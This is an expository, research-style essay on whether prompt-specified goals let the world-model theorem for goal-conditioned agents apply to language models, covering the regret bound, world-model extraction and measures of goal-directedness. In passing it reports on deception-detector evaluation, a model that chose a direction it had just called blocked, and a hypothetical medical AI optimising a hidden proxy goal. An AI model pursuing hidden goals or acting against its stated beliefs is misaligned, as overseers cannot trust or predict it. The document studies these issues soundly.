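# Whether prompt-specified goals make a language model a goal-conditioned agent

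## Goal-conditioned agents and the theorem that they contain world models

A goal-conditioned agent takes a goal as one of its inputs, so the same agent acts differently when given a different goal. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any such agent has a predictive model of its environment if it achieves a wide enough range of goals nearly as well as possible. The paper also shows that an outsider can reconstruct this model from the actions the agent picks under different goals. The proof does not depend on how the agent was designed or trained.

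Other writers have applied the result to large language models. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team cited it as proof that an agent must have learned a world model if it generalises across enough tasks, and trained a language model to simulate terminals, websites and phone screens. A researcher's blog post on the theorem, *No World Model, No General AI*, opens with recent progress in language models.

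The theorem's agent, though, receives its goal as a formula through a dedicated input. A language model has no separate input for goals, only text that may include an instruction. Applying the theorem to a language model requires the instruction to serve the same function as the formula, and whether it does is less obvious than citations of the theorem suggest.

### Language models and the agents built from them

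A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the tokens so far. It first learns to predict the next token across a vast body of text, in a stage called pretraining. In post-training, developers then adjust it with example answers and with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely, until it follows instructions and uses tools fairly reliably. The prompt is the text the model receives before it starts to write. Its opening part, the system prompt, contains standing instructions, usually from whoever deploys the model. A prompted goal is a goal given to the model in the prompt.

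Engineers turn a model into an agent by running it in a loop with an environment, such as a command line, a web browser or a company's booking system. The model writes a command, software executes it and adds the output to the transcript as text, and the model reads the transcript and writes its next command.

Researchers already describe such systems in the notation of goal-conditioned agents. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes π(a | h, g) for the probability of each action a, given the history h and the task g. A language model fits this scheme if its token sequence starts with the task and then alternates between observations and actions. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) uses a similar setup in which the goals are descriptions in ordinary language. But the formula in *Belief-State Engine* (2026) has no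 separate variable for the goal. It treats the model as a map from histories to actions, with the system prompt and transcript combined in a single string. All three papers describe the same sort of software, so including g in the formula doesn't settle whether a language model is a goal-conditioned agent.

Pretraining also leaves open whether a language model has a world model. Zhu points out that internet text is full of actions and their consequences, so a network trained to predict it may well learn how the world responds to what people do. But he cautions that a model can predict plausible sequences without having learned accurately what each action leads to, particularly in unfamiliar situations or over many steps. Part of the theorem's appeal is that it would avoid this uncertainty by starting from what an agent can do.

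### Environments, goals and depth

Richens and colleagues model the environment as a controlled Markov process, which is a Markov decision process from reinforcement learning without the rewards and discount factor. It consists of the states S that the environment can be in, the actions A that the agent can take, and a transition function P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action.

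Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, gives a small example in which an agent can try to move left or right along a row of five positions, numbered from −2 to 2. A move to the right succeeds with probability p_R and a move to the left with probability p_L. A failed move leaves the agent where it was. An agent that moves outward from either end lands back at position 0. Someone who knows this layout has only p_R and p_L left to learn.

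In the theorem, a world model is an approximation, with bounded error, of the transition function, which describes how the environment's state changes. This definition is narrower than common usage, which, as Zhu notes, includes video generators and learned simulators. It also excludes internal representations of the current state, such as the position on a game board, which interpretability researchers often call world models.

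Goals come next, and here the definitions matter a good deal for language models. A basic goal has two parts:

- a set of state-action pairs that count as success, for instance "at position 2, with any action";
- a time operator, which is *now*, *next* (at the following step) or *eventually* (at any later time).

The notation comes from linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. Every goal written in this notation is either true or false of a given trajectory, the record of states and actions that an agent produces.

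A sequence of basic goals, ⟨φ₁, φ₂, …, φₙ⟩, requires the agent to achieve each sub-goal in order. A composite goal is a disjunction of sequences, written ψ₁ ∨ ψ₂, and requires the agent to complete at least one of them. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence, and Ψₙ is the set of all composite goals of depth n or less.

Sequential goals are strict. For example, under the goal "eventually reach either end, then be at position 0 at the next step", only the first arrival at an end counts. If the agent's outward move then fails, it has failed the whole goal and cannot step back and try again. Without this rule, an agent could succeed at almost anything by repetition, and its success would depend much less on the probabilities.

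Richens and colleagues illustrate composite goals with a maintenance robot that has to deal with a faulty machine. The robot can either repair the machine itself, through a fixed series of actions that must each have a required outcome, or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The repair is a long sequence, the alert is a single "eventually" goal, and the robot's task is the disjunction of the two. To choose well, the robot needs some knowledge of how likely each option is to work, which depends on how difficult the repair is and how hard it is to find an engineer.

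### The policy and the regret bound

The agent is a goal-conditioned policy π(a | h; ψ), a rule that takes a goal ψ and a history h of states and actions, and returns the next action a. The definition doesn't restrict how the rule is implemented, so the agent could be a planner, a neural network or a lookup table.

What makes an agent general, in this framework, is a guarantee on its performance:

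P(success at ψ under π) ≥ (1 − δ) × (best achievable P(success at ψ)), for every goal ψ in Ψₙ

The guarantee is a regret bound, where δ, between 0 and 1, is the failure rate. An agent that meets the bound with δ = 0 is optimal, while any agent meets it with δ = 1.

In the five-position example, suppose the goal is to reach an end and then return to 0 in one step. An agent that always goes left succeeds with probability p_L, and one that always goes right succeeds with probability p_R. If p_R is 0.8 and p_L is 0.72, going left falls one tenth short of the best achievable success rate, so a failure rate of δ = 0.1 allows that choice but δ = 0.05 does not. An observer who knows only that the agent's failure rate is at most 0.05, and who sees it go right for this goal, can therefore infer that p_R is at least 0.95 times p_L. The recovery procedure in the proof builds on inferences of this kind.

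The allowed shortfall is proportional, so an agent can fail almost every time at a nearly impossible goal and still satisfy the bound. The bound is demanding because it must hold for every goal in Ψₙ. Cifuentes notes that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. Even in the five-position world, depth two allows more than 2 to the power of a million distinct formulas. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for any δ below 1, a suboptimal agent breaks the bound on some sufficiently deep goal. The result covers deterministic policies that depend only on the current state and the goal.

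That does not contradict the theorem, which fixes a maximum depth in advance, but it does make the premise hard to satisfy when n is large, which is where the conclusion is strongest. Richens and colleagues can reply that their proof needs the bound only on a small subset of Ψₙ, consisting of n composite goals of a particular form. This makes the premise easier to satisfy in practice, though an agent's success at other goals, however many, does not count in the proof.

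### Theorem 1

Let p be the true probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and let p̂ be an estimate of it. If an agent satisfies the regret bound with failure rate δ for all goals up to depth n, where n is greater than 1, then its policy determines an estimate p̂ for every such transition, with

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The left side is the size of the error. On the right, the factor p(1 − p) is largest when p = 1/2 and zero for transitions that always or never happen, so those probabilities can be recovered exactly from the policy. The denominator grows with goal depth and shrinks as the failure rate rises, so more accurate models can be recovered from agents that fail less often or can handle deeper goals.

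The bound is looser than the theorem's reputation might suggest. For a transition with p = 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the estimate of p can be off by about 0.24 at depth 11, which is too much to be very useful. The error is at most 0.075 at depth 101 and about 0.024 at depth 1,001. Even an agent that manages only a tenth of the best achievable success rate (δ = 0.9) pins p down to within about 0.07 if it does so on goals of depth 1,001. The bound is less informative for rare events. For p = 0.01, depth 101 and δ = 0.1, the permitted error is about 0.015, more than the probability itself, so the agent could treat the event as impossible and remain within its guarantee. Richens and colleagues likewise conclude that an imperfect agent with a limited horizon need only learn the more common transitions. They also derive a sharper estimate for agents that are close to optimal at large depth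 n, where the error shrinks roughly as δ/√n + 1/n. At depth 1 the formula gives no bound, and a separate theorem on one-step goals explains why.

The proof rests on these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions.
- It is stationary, so the transition probabilities do not change over time.
- Every state is reachable from every other by some sequence of actions.
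- The agent observes the full state.
- The policy is deterministic: the same history and goal always produce the same action.

A language model running as an agent fits most of these assumptions poorly. It normally samples its output at random, it sees only what its commands print out about the computer system, and some of its actions, such as deleting the only copy of a file, may be irreversible.

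The reachability assumption also removes the trade-off from the maintenance robot example. Richens and colleagues prove in their first lemma that if every state is reachable and time is unlimited, the best policy achieves any single "eventually" goal with certainty. Under these assumptions, their robot should look for the engineer, however long that takes. The trade-off exists only if the robot can miss its chance, for instance because the engineer goes home. In the proof, the difficulty comes from "next" sub-goals, which allow no second attempt.

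Cifuentes has since dropped two of the assumptions. His version covers agents that act at random to some degree and agents that see only part of the state, but it requires δ to be below one half. This is because the proof has the agent choose between two options, and an agent that chooses by tossing a fair coin has at least half of the best achievable chance of success, even though its choices carry no information. So the randomness of language models probably doesn't by itself rule out applying the theorem to them.

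In Cifuentes's extension of the theorem to partial observation, goals still refer to the true state of the world, even where the agent cannot see it, so an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell. He notes that if goals referred to observations instead, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. The extreme case is an agent whose observations never vary. A language model gets both its goals and its observations as text, so anyone applying the extended theorem to it has to say which states of the world that text refers to.

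### What the authors claim and disclaim

Richens and colleagues conclude that learning such a policy is "informationally equivalent" to learning an accurate world model. They also conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents, meaning that no general agent can be trained without learning how its environment works. They make the bolder claim that "there is no capability without understanding" in the lay summary of the conference version, *General agents need world models*.

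Their paper makes a narrower claim than the slogan. The theorem establishes that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses the model for planning or anything else, and they decline to make deeper claims about what the agent knows. A lookup table that stored a good action for every history and goal would meet all the conditions. One could recover the transition probabilities from it, yet the table doesn't plan or, on most views, understand anything. The proof therefore supports the word "understanding" in the lay summary only in a quite thin sense.

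The procedure recovers a model of the actual environment, which may differ from the internal model that produced the agent's actions. To recover that internal model, Richens and colleagues assume instead that the agent does nearly as well as possible as judged by its own model, whether or not that model is accurate. The same procedure then returns the agent's own model. An agent may also know its environment well but plan so badly that it fails the regret bound. The theorem then does not apply to it, though methods that examine its internal activations might still find the knowledge.

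The result appeals to people who work on language models partly because it assumes that the agent is competent but does not assume that it is rational. Older results, such as Leonard Savage's in decision theory, start from axioms about consistent preferences and conclude that the agent behaves as if it had beliefs and a utility function. Richens and colleagues object that one can fit such beliefs and utilities even to an agent that acts purely at random, so the fit is no evidence of what the agent has learned. Current AI systems also do not satisfy the axioms. Success rates can be measured without first deciding whether a language model wants anything.

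The paper also chooses to count instruction following among the goals it covers, and describes it as the kind of goal-directed behaviour that people typically want from AI agents. In its framework, an instruction is a formula over states and actions that someone has already fixed, and every trajectory either satisfies the formula or does not. A prompt such as "Tidy up this repository" comes with neither a formula nor fixed states and actions, although a reader could easily take the paper's description to cover a chatbot following such a prompt.

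## How a world model is read off an agent's choices between goals

The proof of the theorem contains a procedure for working out transition probabilities from an agent's choices. An observer gives the agent one goal after another and records only its first action under each, without examining the agent's internals or measuring how often it succeeds. Recovering a world model this way is called extraction. Everything extraction reveals about the environment comes from how the agent's choice changes with the goal, so it matters a great deal whether the agent and the observer have the same goal in mind.

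### A bet on the number of successes

Suppose an observer wants to know p, the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Richens and colleagues set the agent a series of N trials. In each trial the agent has to get to s, however long that takes, and do a there. The trial is a success if the next state is s′ and a failure if it is any other state. The composite goal gives the agent two ways to win:

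- open with action a, and then have at most k successes in the N trials;
- open with some other action b, and then have more than k successes.

An agent that opens with a can achieve the goal only if k or fewer trials succeed, and one that opens with b only if more than k do. Any other opening action fails immediately. After the opening action, the agent can't influence how many trials succeed, because every trial requires the same action in the same state. It only has to keep returning to s, which the reachability assumption makes possible.

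The number of successes, X, therefore behaves like the number of heads in N tosses of a biased coin. An optimal agent opens with a if P(X ≤ k) is larger than P(X > k), and with b if it is smaller. As the observer raises k from 0 to N, "at most k" becomes easier to achieve and "more than k" becomes harder, so at some point the agent switches from b to a. The smallest k at which it opens with a, written k\*, is the median of X. This median is within one of the mean, Np, so k\*/N estimates p.

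An agent with a failure rate δ above zero may switch early or late, but the regret bound limits the error by requiring P(X ≤ k\*) and P(X ≥ k\*) to both be at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). For δ = 0 this minimum is one half, so k\* must be a median. It is 0.47 for δ = 0.1 and 0.09 for δ = 0.9, so even a very unreliable agent can't switch far out in the tails. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much probability can lie far from the mean, turns this into the error bound of Theorem 1.

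Each trial contains two sub-goals (take action a in state s, then land in s′ or elsewhere), and the opening action adds one more, so a goal with N trials has depth 2N + 1. The observer repeats the series for each combination of s, a and s′.

### An example with ten trials

Let p = 0.7 and N = 10. The table shows the chance of winning each bet for the values of k that matter, and which bet each of two agents would choose. The agent in the last column is described below.

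| k | P(X ≤ k) | P(X > k) | Optimal agent's bet | Bet of an agent that misreads the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | more than k | more than k |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | more than k | more than k |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | at most k | more than k |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | at most k | at most k |
| 9 | 0.97 | 0.03 | at most k | at most k |

The optimal agent switches at k = 7, and 7/10 is exactly right. (The published pseudocode subtracts half a step and would return 0.65, a difference that disappears as N grows.)

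With ten trials, the goal depth is 21 and the error bound for δ = 0.1 is about 0.15. The bound is pessimistic here. An agent that still bet on "more than 7" at k = 7 would have a 38% chance of winning instead of 62%. That shortfall is more than a third, so any agent with a failure rate of 0.1 has to switch at exactly 7. But the observer doesn't know p, and an optimal agent would switch at 7 for any p between about 0.65 and 0.74. More trials would narrow that range.

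### Changing only the goal input

An agent that knows p exactly and calculates perfectly might still misread the goals, taking "at most k" to mean "fewer than k" and "more than k" to mean "k or more". At k = 7 it compares the chance of six or fewer successes, 0.35, with the chance of seven or more, 0.65, and opens with b. It switches at k = 8. An observer who assumes that the agent read the goal correctly will conclude that p is 0.8, even though the environment and the agent's knowledge of it are unchanged.

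This mistake matters less as the number of trials grows, because the switch is always just one step late. With 1,000 trials the estimate would be 0.701. Adding trials doesn't reduce the error from other misreadings. Suppose action a leads to a state next to s′ one time in ten, and the agent counts this as a success too. Its bets then reflect a probability of 0.8 however many trials the goal contains, and a larger N only makes the observer more confident in the wrong estimate.

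A cruder agent might always take whichever option the goal lists first. In a logical formula, "A or B" means the same as "B or A", but a sentence has to put one of them first. If "at most k" comes first, the agent always opens with a, even at k = 0, where that option requires all ten trials to fail, which has a chance of about six in a million. Because the agent never switches, the rule in the proof sets k\* to 0, which gives an estimate of p = 0. If "more than k" comes first, the agent always opens with b and the estimate is 1.

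Both patterns violate the regret bound when p = 0.7. But an observer who doesn't know p couldn't rule out the estimate of 0, since a perfectly competent agent would also bet on "at most k" every time if a never led to s′. The estimate of 1 is easier to reject, because at k = 10 the agent is betting on eleven successes in ten trials. So listing the options in both orders exposes this agent in any environment.

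Defenders of applying the theorem to language models can reply to these examples that it needs no separate condition about understanding. The failure rate measures success at the goal as the formula defines it, so misreading a goal counts as failing at it, and an agent that meets the regret bound must have understood its goals well enough. This reply is logically sound. At k = 7, the misreading agent falls 38% short of the best achievable chance, so the theorem with δ = 0.1 doesn't apply to it. With 1,000 trials, the same misreading leaves it only about 5% short, but the estimate is then also nearly correct.

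It is hard to check whether an agent meets the bound, because calculating its shortfall requires the best achievable chance of success, which depends on p, the value the observer is trying to learn. The method of Lu and colleagues tests one transition at a time by offering the agent a choice between "exactly r successes" and "exactly r + 1". For ten trials and δ = 0.1, its error bound is about 0.08 when p = 0.7, roughly half that of Theorem 1. But the method explicitly requires the true p or a reliable estimate, for example from a simulator or logged data, before it can certify the agent on a transition.

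Lu and colleagues also prove that an observer who skips this check can draw the wrong conclusion. If an agent misses the bound by more than a given margin on every goal in some set, one can construct a false world model under which the same behaviour would have met the bound. The misreading agent is a small example, because all its bets would be optimal if p were 0.8.

Extraction seems to work even when agents are fairly incompetent. Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, on agents that had learned from random walks of 500 to 10,000 steps. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee in Theorem 1 is empty for them. The average error was still low. For goals of depth 50, it fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. However, these agents planned with an explicit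 model and received each goal in exact form, so their only mistakes were about the environment. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well extraction works when agents misread goals.

### Goal, environment and policy

Richens and colleagues draw a triangle between environment, goal and policy. Planning works out a policy from an environment and a goal, extraction works out the environment from a policy and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning works out the goal from a policy and an environment. In the example, an agent that switches at k = 8 may have read the goal correctly in a world where p is near 0.8, or misread it in a world where p is 0.7, since its choices are consistent with both.

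*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses two well-documented difficulties of inverse reinforcement learning. Different reward functions can lead to the same behaviour, so even perfect knowledge of the policy may leave several candidate goals. The method also needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how an agent's actions depend on its reward. One such model assumes that the agent acts optimally apart from some random noise. A wrong assumption can produce a wrong goal, and many standard behavioural models are not robust to even a small error in the assumed transition probabilities.

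Skalse and Abate cite impossibility results by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann on learning the goal and the behavioural model together. A learner that favours the simplest combination of the two will always have degenerate solutions available, which fit the behaviour but get the goal wrong.

Extraction also relies on a behavioural model, the regret bound. Its main advantage over inverse reinforcement learning is that the observer chooses the goal and so doesn't have to infer it. With a language model, that advantage depends on how well the observer knows what the model takes the prompt to mean. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) similarly reports that researchers who study language models are often unsure about both the model's goals and its beliefs, so its behaviour is compatible with many combinations of the two. The paper suggests working with more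 agentic models, whose actions can contradict what they say.

Such contradictions do occur, but they also complicate extraction. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) analysed 3,194 decisions that gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, made over 200 episodes in a grid world. It describes three cases in which the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then chose it anyway, but these were picked as illustrations and don't show how common the problem is. The paper also used a form of inverse reinforcement learning to infer which states the model preferred. On held-out data, the inferred preferences predicted only 45% of the model's actions after it had reasoned, and 29% before. If a model's bets don't follow from what it believes about p, extraction will get its beliefs wrong even when it gets the goal right.

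### When the agent's own model may be wrong

The misreading agent knew the true value of p, but agents can also be wrong about their environment or have beliefs that an observer cannot check. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study an observer who watches an agent in one environment and wants to predict what it will do in another. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility according to an internal causal model. Their main results also assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the environment where the observer watched it.

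Even then, the observer may be unable to predict anything. Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also influences. Two internal models can agree on everything the observer could have recorded, yet differ about patients who also take a drug that holds blood pressure at a fixed level. For these patients, one model gives treatment 1 an expected utility of 0.8 and treatment 0 an expected utility of 0.2. The other gives treatment 1 0.4 and treatment 0 0.8. The AI would choose opposite treatments depending on which model it has, and no record of its past decisions can show which one that is.

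Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a decision in a situation like this. They also show that the observer cannot rule out any decision if the agent learns that part of its environment has changed but not how.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) summarises these results as strict limits on inferring goals from behaviour. That goes a little beyond the theorems, which are about predicting decisions and assume that the observer can see the agent's utility. Bellot and colleagues discuss hidden goals later, when they suppose that the AI is really optimising a proxy for the patient's health. If nothing is known about how the proxy relates to the measured outcome, the AI's behaviour gives no information about what it would choose in the new environment.

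In the example, if the AI's goal is known, treatment 1 can be worse than treatment 0 by at most 0.4 in the AI's estimation. If the AI instead has a proxy goal that counts at least 90% of the measured good outcomes as good, the limit rises to 0.64, which still gives the observer some information. If the goal is known but the AI's internal model may be slightly wrong about the original environment, the limit is 0.55. Uncertainty about either the goal or the model weakens the same prediction, and the observer has to make an assumption about each.

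Extraction yields more than the observer learns in the medical example, where the AI pursues a single objective, because it tests the agent on a series of goals in the same environment. Each answer narrows down p. But even exact transition probabilities would not settle the medical case. Richens and colleagues point out that these probabilities don't reveal which of two variables that change together causes the other, and predicting the effect of the extra drug depends on causal facts of that kind.

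### Random choices, hidden states and simpler goals

Cifuentes extends extraction to agents that act partly at random, which brings it closer to the case of a language model. His method compares how likely the agent is to open with a and with b, and looks for the k at which the more likely action changes. In the example with ten trials and δ = 0.1, the agent must open with a at least 74% of the time at k = 7. The extension requires δ to be below one half and gives a looser guarantee. For p = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error bound with ten trials is about 0.34, compared with 0.15 for a deterministic agent. With 1,000 trials, the bound for the partly random agent falls to 0.02. The theorem also takes the agent's action probabilities as given, so anyone applying it to a language model would have to estimate them, for instance by asking the model the same question many times.

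The result extends to agents that see only part of the state because only the opening bet requires any knowledge. After its opening action, an agent that cannot tell where it is can move at random. It will eventually have taken action a in state s as many times as the goal requires, and its chance of winning is as good as that of an agent that sees everything. The argument depends on unlimited time, and Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if slow success counted for less than fast success. People who deploy language models usually limit the number of steps, so this restriction matters in practice.

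His last result may be the most useful one for prompts. Written out as a formula, "at most 7 successes in 10 trials" lists every sequence of outcomes with 7 or fewer successes, 968 in all. "More than 7" lists the other 56. With 50 trials, the two lists together have over a quadrillion sequences. A formula that long can't fit in a prompt, so the prompt would have to use the English phrase, which is short because it leaves the reader to work out which sequences count.

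Cifuentes proves that goals with just two sequences, a run of r successes and a run of m failures, are enough. When p = 0.7, the chance of three successes in a row is 0.34, of a single failure 0.30, and of four successes in a row 0.24. An optimal agent therefore prefers three successes to one failure, but one failure to four successes. These two choices place p between 0.68 and 0.72, with a goal depth of only 9. In general, the error shrinks in proportion to log N / N for deterministic agents with δ below one half. Goals like these are short enough to spell out in a prompt, which removes one source of misreading, although the prompt still has to make clear what s, a and s′ are.

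### What a prompt would have to provide

In the theorem, the goal input does several jobs that are easy to overlook because a formula does them automatically. For extraction to work on a language model, prompts would have to meet these conditions:

- Each prompt has a fixed meaning. The observer needs a rule, set before seeing any behaviour, that assigns a formal goal to each instruction. Such a rule is an interpretation map. An observer who could choose the reading afterwards could make a switch at k = 8 fit either 0.7 or 0.8.
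- One policy answers all the queries. The estimate comes from comparing the agent's choice at k = 6 with its choice at k = 7. If changing the prompt also changes which policy is responding, the switch isn't a fact about any single agent.
- All the queries concern one environment. A prompt can describe circumstances as well as a goal, so two prompts that are supposed to differ only in k must not also suggest different states, actions or odds.
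- The agent pursues the goal that the prompt states. If it has some other reason to open with b, for example because b takes less effort, it will switch too late, and the observer will overestimate p.
- Chances of success decide the agent's choice, and wording does not. An observer can test this without knowing p, by swapping the order of the options or rephrasing them. Neither change affects which trajectories satisfy the goal, so k\* should stay where it was.

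## Whether a prompt counts as a goal input

There is a short formal argument that a prompt counts as a goal input. Suppose an interpretation map assigns a goal in Ψₙ to each instruction in some set. For each goal ψ that the map covers, choose one instruction x_ψ that expresses it. Let M(a | x_ψ, h) be the probability that the model issues command a next when its context contains x_ψ and the history h of commands and outputs. Define π(a | h; ψ) = M(a | x_ψ, h). This rule takes a history and a goal and returns action probabilities, so it is a goal-conditioned policy of the kind that Cifuentes's version of the theorem allows.

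The argument requires one instruction per goal because different wordings can express the same goal. In the five-position world, "go to position 2" and "go to the rightmost position" correspond to the same formula. If a model responds to them differently, it has two policies for one goal, and someone has to choose between them. The regret bound can cover only goals that some instruction expresses.

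Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*, similarly described a language model with the prompt as the goal and the next token as the action. At the level of single tokens, the environment is trivial because writing a token always makes the text one token longer, so extraction has no unknown probabilities to recover. The text also never gets shorter, which breaks the assumption that every state is reachable from every other. Zhang and colleagues use the model's own token probabilities as the transition function and conclude that the model is a "world model" as well as a policy. But the theorem is about the results of the model's actions, and these probabilities only describe which actions it takes.

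More recent work, including *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration*, gives language models actions with effects outside the text. *Planning without Search* (2025) trains a goal-conditioned value function on earlier attempts, good and bad, and uses it to evaluate a language model agent's thoughts. Other papers, like *Belief-State Engine*, leave the goal out of the notation. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) combines the instruction and the history into one "decision context". In *Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (2025), the policy consists of the model, a prompt template and the generation settings, so changing the template changes the policy. The difference is mostly one of notation, since a family of policies, one per prompt, is mathematically the same as a single policy with the prompt as an extra input.

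### The triviality objection

The formal argument applies too widely. Any program that reads text has the form π(a | h; ψ), even one that ignores the instruction, because a rule that depends only on h can be written as a function of h and ψ that is constant in ψ. If having this form is enough to make a language model a goal-conditioned policy, we learn almost nothing about the model by calling it one.

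Vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements, can sometimes act almost independently of the instruction. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) replaced an instruction to put salad dressing in a basket with strings such as "xxx", and the robot made nearly the same movements as before. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) blanked out the instructions given to a model called OpenVLA-OFT. Its results barely changed on one set of tasks and fell significantly only on a set of long tasks. *LangForce* (2026) trained a model without instructions. The model succeeded 44.6% of the time across 24 tabletop tasks, against 47.8% for a version that received instructions, because the training and test scenes were so similar that the image was usually enough to identify the task.

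Newer robot models seem to do better. Wulff (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, examined two of them by swapping internal activations between runs. Both reacted strongly to empty instructions and especially to changes of direction, but much less to abstract rephrasing or to mentions of absent objects. A language model at a command line also has less chance to guess its task from its surroundings. Still, these cases show that a system can score well on a benchmark while hardly using its instruction input.

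### Ruling out the trivial cases

The regret bound rules out a program that ignores its goal. The simplest goals in Ψₙ include "take action a now" for each action a, and a competent agent achieves these with certainty. A deterministic program that ignores the goal takes the same action for all of them, so it always fails at least one, and its failure rate δ is 1. If the program acts at random, there is at least one action that it takes no more than half the time, so δ is at least 0.5. Cifuentes's requirement that δ be below 0.5 therefore excludes the random program too.

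But the bound means little unless someone has fixed the interpretation map beforehand. Suppose a program opens with action a if the prompt has an odd number of letters and with b if it has an even number. In the earlier example with ten trials and p = 0.7, an optimal agent opens with b for k = 0 to 6 and with a for k = 7 to 10. An interpreter who knows p could watch the program and then declare that seven of the even prompts express the bets for k = 0 to 6 and that four of the odd prompts express the rest. Under this map, every opening bet is optimal and extraction returns exactly 0.7, even though all the knowledge about the environment came from the interpreter.

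MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, warn of the same problem in a different setting, since for any policy one can make up a utility function that the policy maximises. With ordinary instructions, the obvious safeguard is to use the words' usual meaning, which English speakers settled before the model was trained. It is also legitimate to use some of the model's behaviour to fit the map from instructions to goals, then test the map on instructions not used in the fitting.

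A weaker requirement, which is easier to check than the regret bound, is that the agent should achieve ψ more often when the instruction expresses ψ than when it expresses something else. A model that goes left 30% of the time when told to go left, and 10% of the time otherwise, passes this test even though its failure rate is at least 0.7. The test needs no estimate of the best achievable chance of success. It would catch both the robot that responds to "xxx" and, with a fixed map, the program that counts letters.

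These requirements also help to interpret Wulff's results. If two wordings express the same goal, it is a good sign when behaviour changes little between them. A robot told to pick up an absent object can't succeed whatever it does, so any behaviour satisfies the bound. The directional instructions are more informative because the correct behaviour differs between them.

### Predicting behaviour from a goal

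Neither requirement settles whether a system has goals in any richer sense. MacDermott and colleagues start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that it is reasonable to ascribe a goal to a system if doing so helps predict its behaviour. To measure how much it helps, they take a candidate utility function and consider agents that maximise it with every level of competence. In simple cases, such an agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β sets the level of competence. They pick the β that best predicts the system's behaviour. The system's score is the average log probability of its actions under that β, minus their average log probability under uniform guessing.

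For example, a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards it scores 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), the maximum for a choice between two actions.

For agents that take instructions, MacDermott and colleagues add that the utility function must be able to depend on the instruction. Suppose an agent can go left or right, and a coin toss decides which way it is told to go. The table applies their definition to four such agents. The first two score columns use whichever utility function fits best, while the third uses a fixed one that rewards the agent for ending up where it was told to go.

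| Agent | Utility depends on position only | Utility depends on position and instruction | Utility rewards obeying | Failure rate δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always obeys | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always goes left | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 1 |
| Always does the opposite | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1 |
| Moves at random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Leaving out the instruction makes the obedient agent appear to have no goal. When the instruction is included, the agent that always goes left still gets full marks, because a simple preference for the left explains everything it does. Only the fixed utility function distinguishes it from the obedient agent, and an interpretation map supplies that kind of function. Even with a fixed utility function, the disobedient agent gets full marks. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest giving a negative score to agents that do worse than chance.

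Their measure is in one respect more demanding than the regret bound. They computed it for optimal agents in a small grid with a cliff along one edge. When they enlarged the goal from one square to four, the score fell from 37.8 to 18.9, although the failure rate was zero in both cases. More policies reach a large goal by accident, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. Similarly, a language model's success at an easy prompted task is weak evidence that the prompt directed it.

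*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds conceptual and technical problems with this definition and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The table gives this some support, since the agent that always goes left scores 0.69 or 0 depending on the utility functions considered. MacDermott and colleagues themselves say that scoring a language model on the text it outputs would not be very insightful, because every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions. The dependence on a chosen goal is less of a problem for applying the theorem, because the observer has to choose the goals anyway.

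### Adapting when actions have different effects

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) instead define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. A thermostat would keep turning the heater on in a cold room even if the heater cooled the air, so neither is an agent on its own. But the thermostat's designers would have built it differently in that case, so the thermostat together with its design process does count as an agent. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues classify the training process of a reinforcement learning system as an agent, but generally not the resulting policy, because the policy is frozen.

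This criterion varies the effects of actions, whereas extraction varies the goal in a fixed environment. A lookup table can satisfy the regret bound, but it would not change if the environment did, so the theorem's agent need not be an agent by this criterion.

A deployed language model's weights are fixed too, but its prompt can state that the commands for "up" and "down" have swapped. If the model then picks the other command, it has adapted much as a person would. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton and colleagues count people as agents partly because they can be told of such changes in ordinary language. Yet one could also say that the model's policy is the same and has only received a different input. Whether the model has adapted depends on whether the notice counts as a change to how the environment works or as one more observation. MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote *Discovering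 Agents*, criticise that paper for leaving this distinction undefined. In their view, the same causal model can contain an agent or not, depending on how someone labels its variables.

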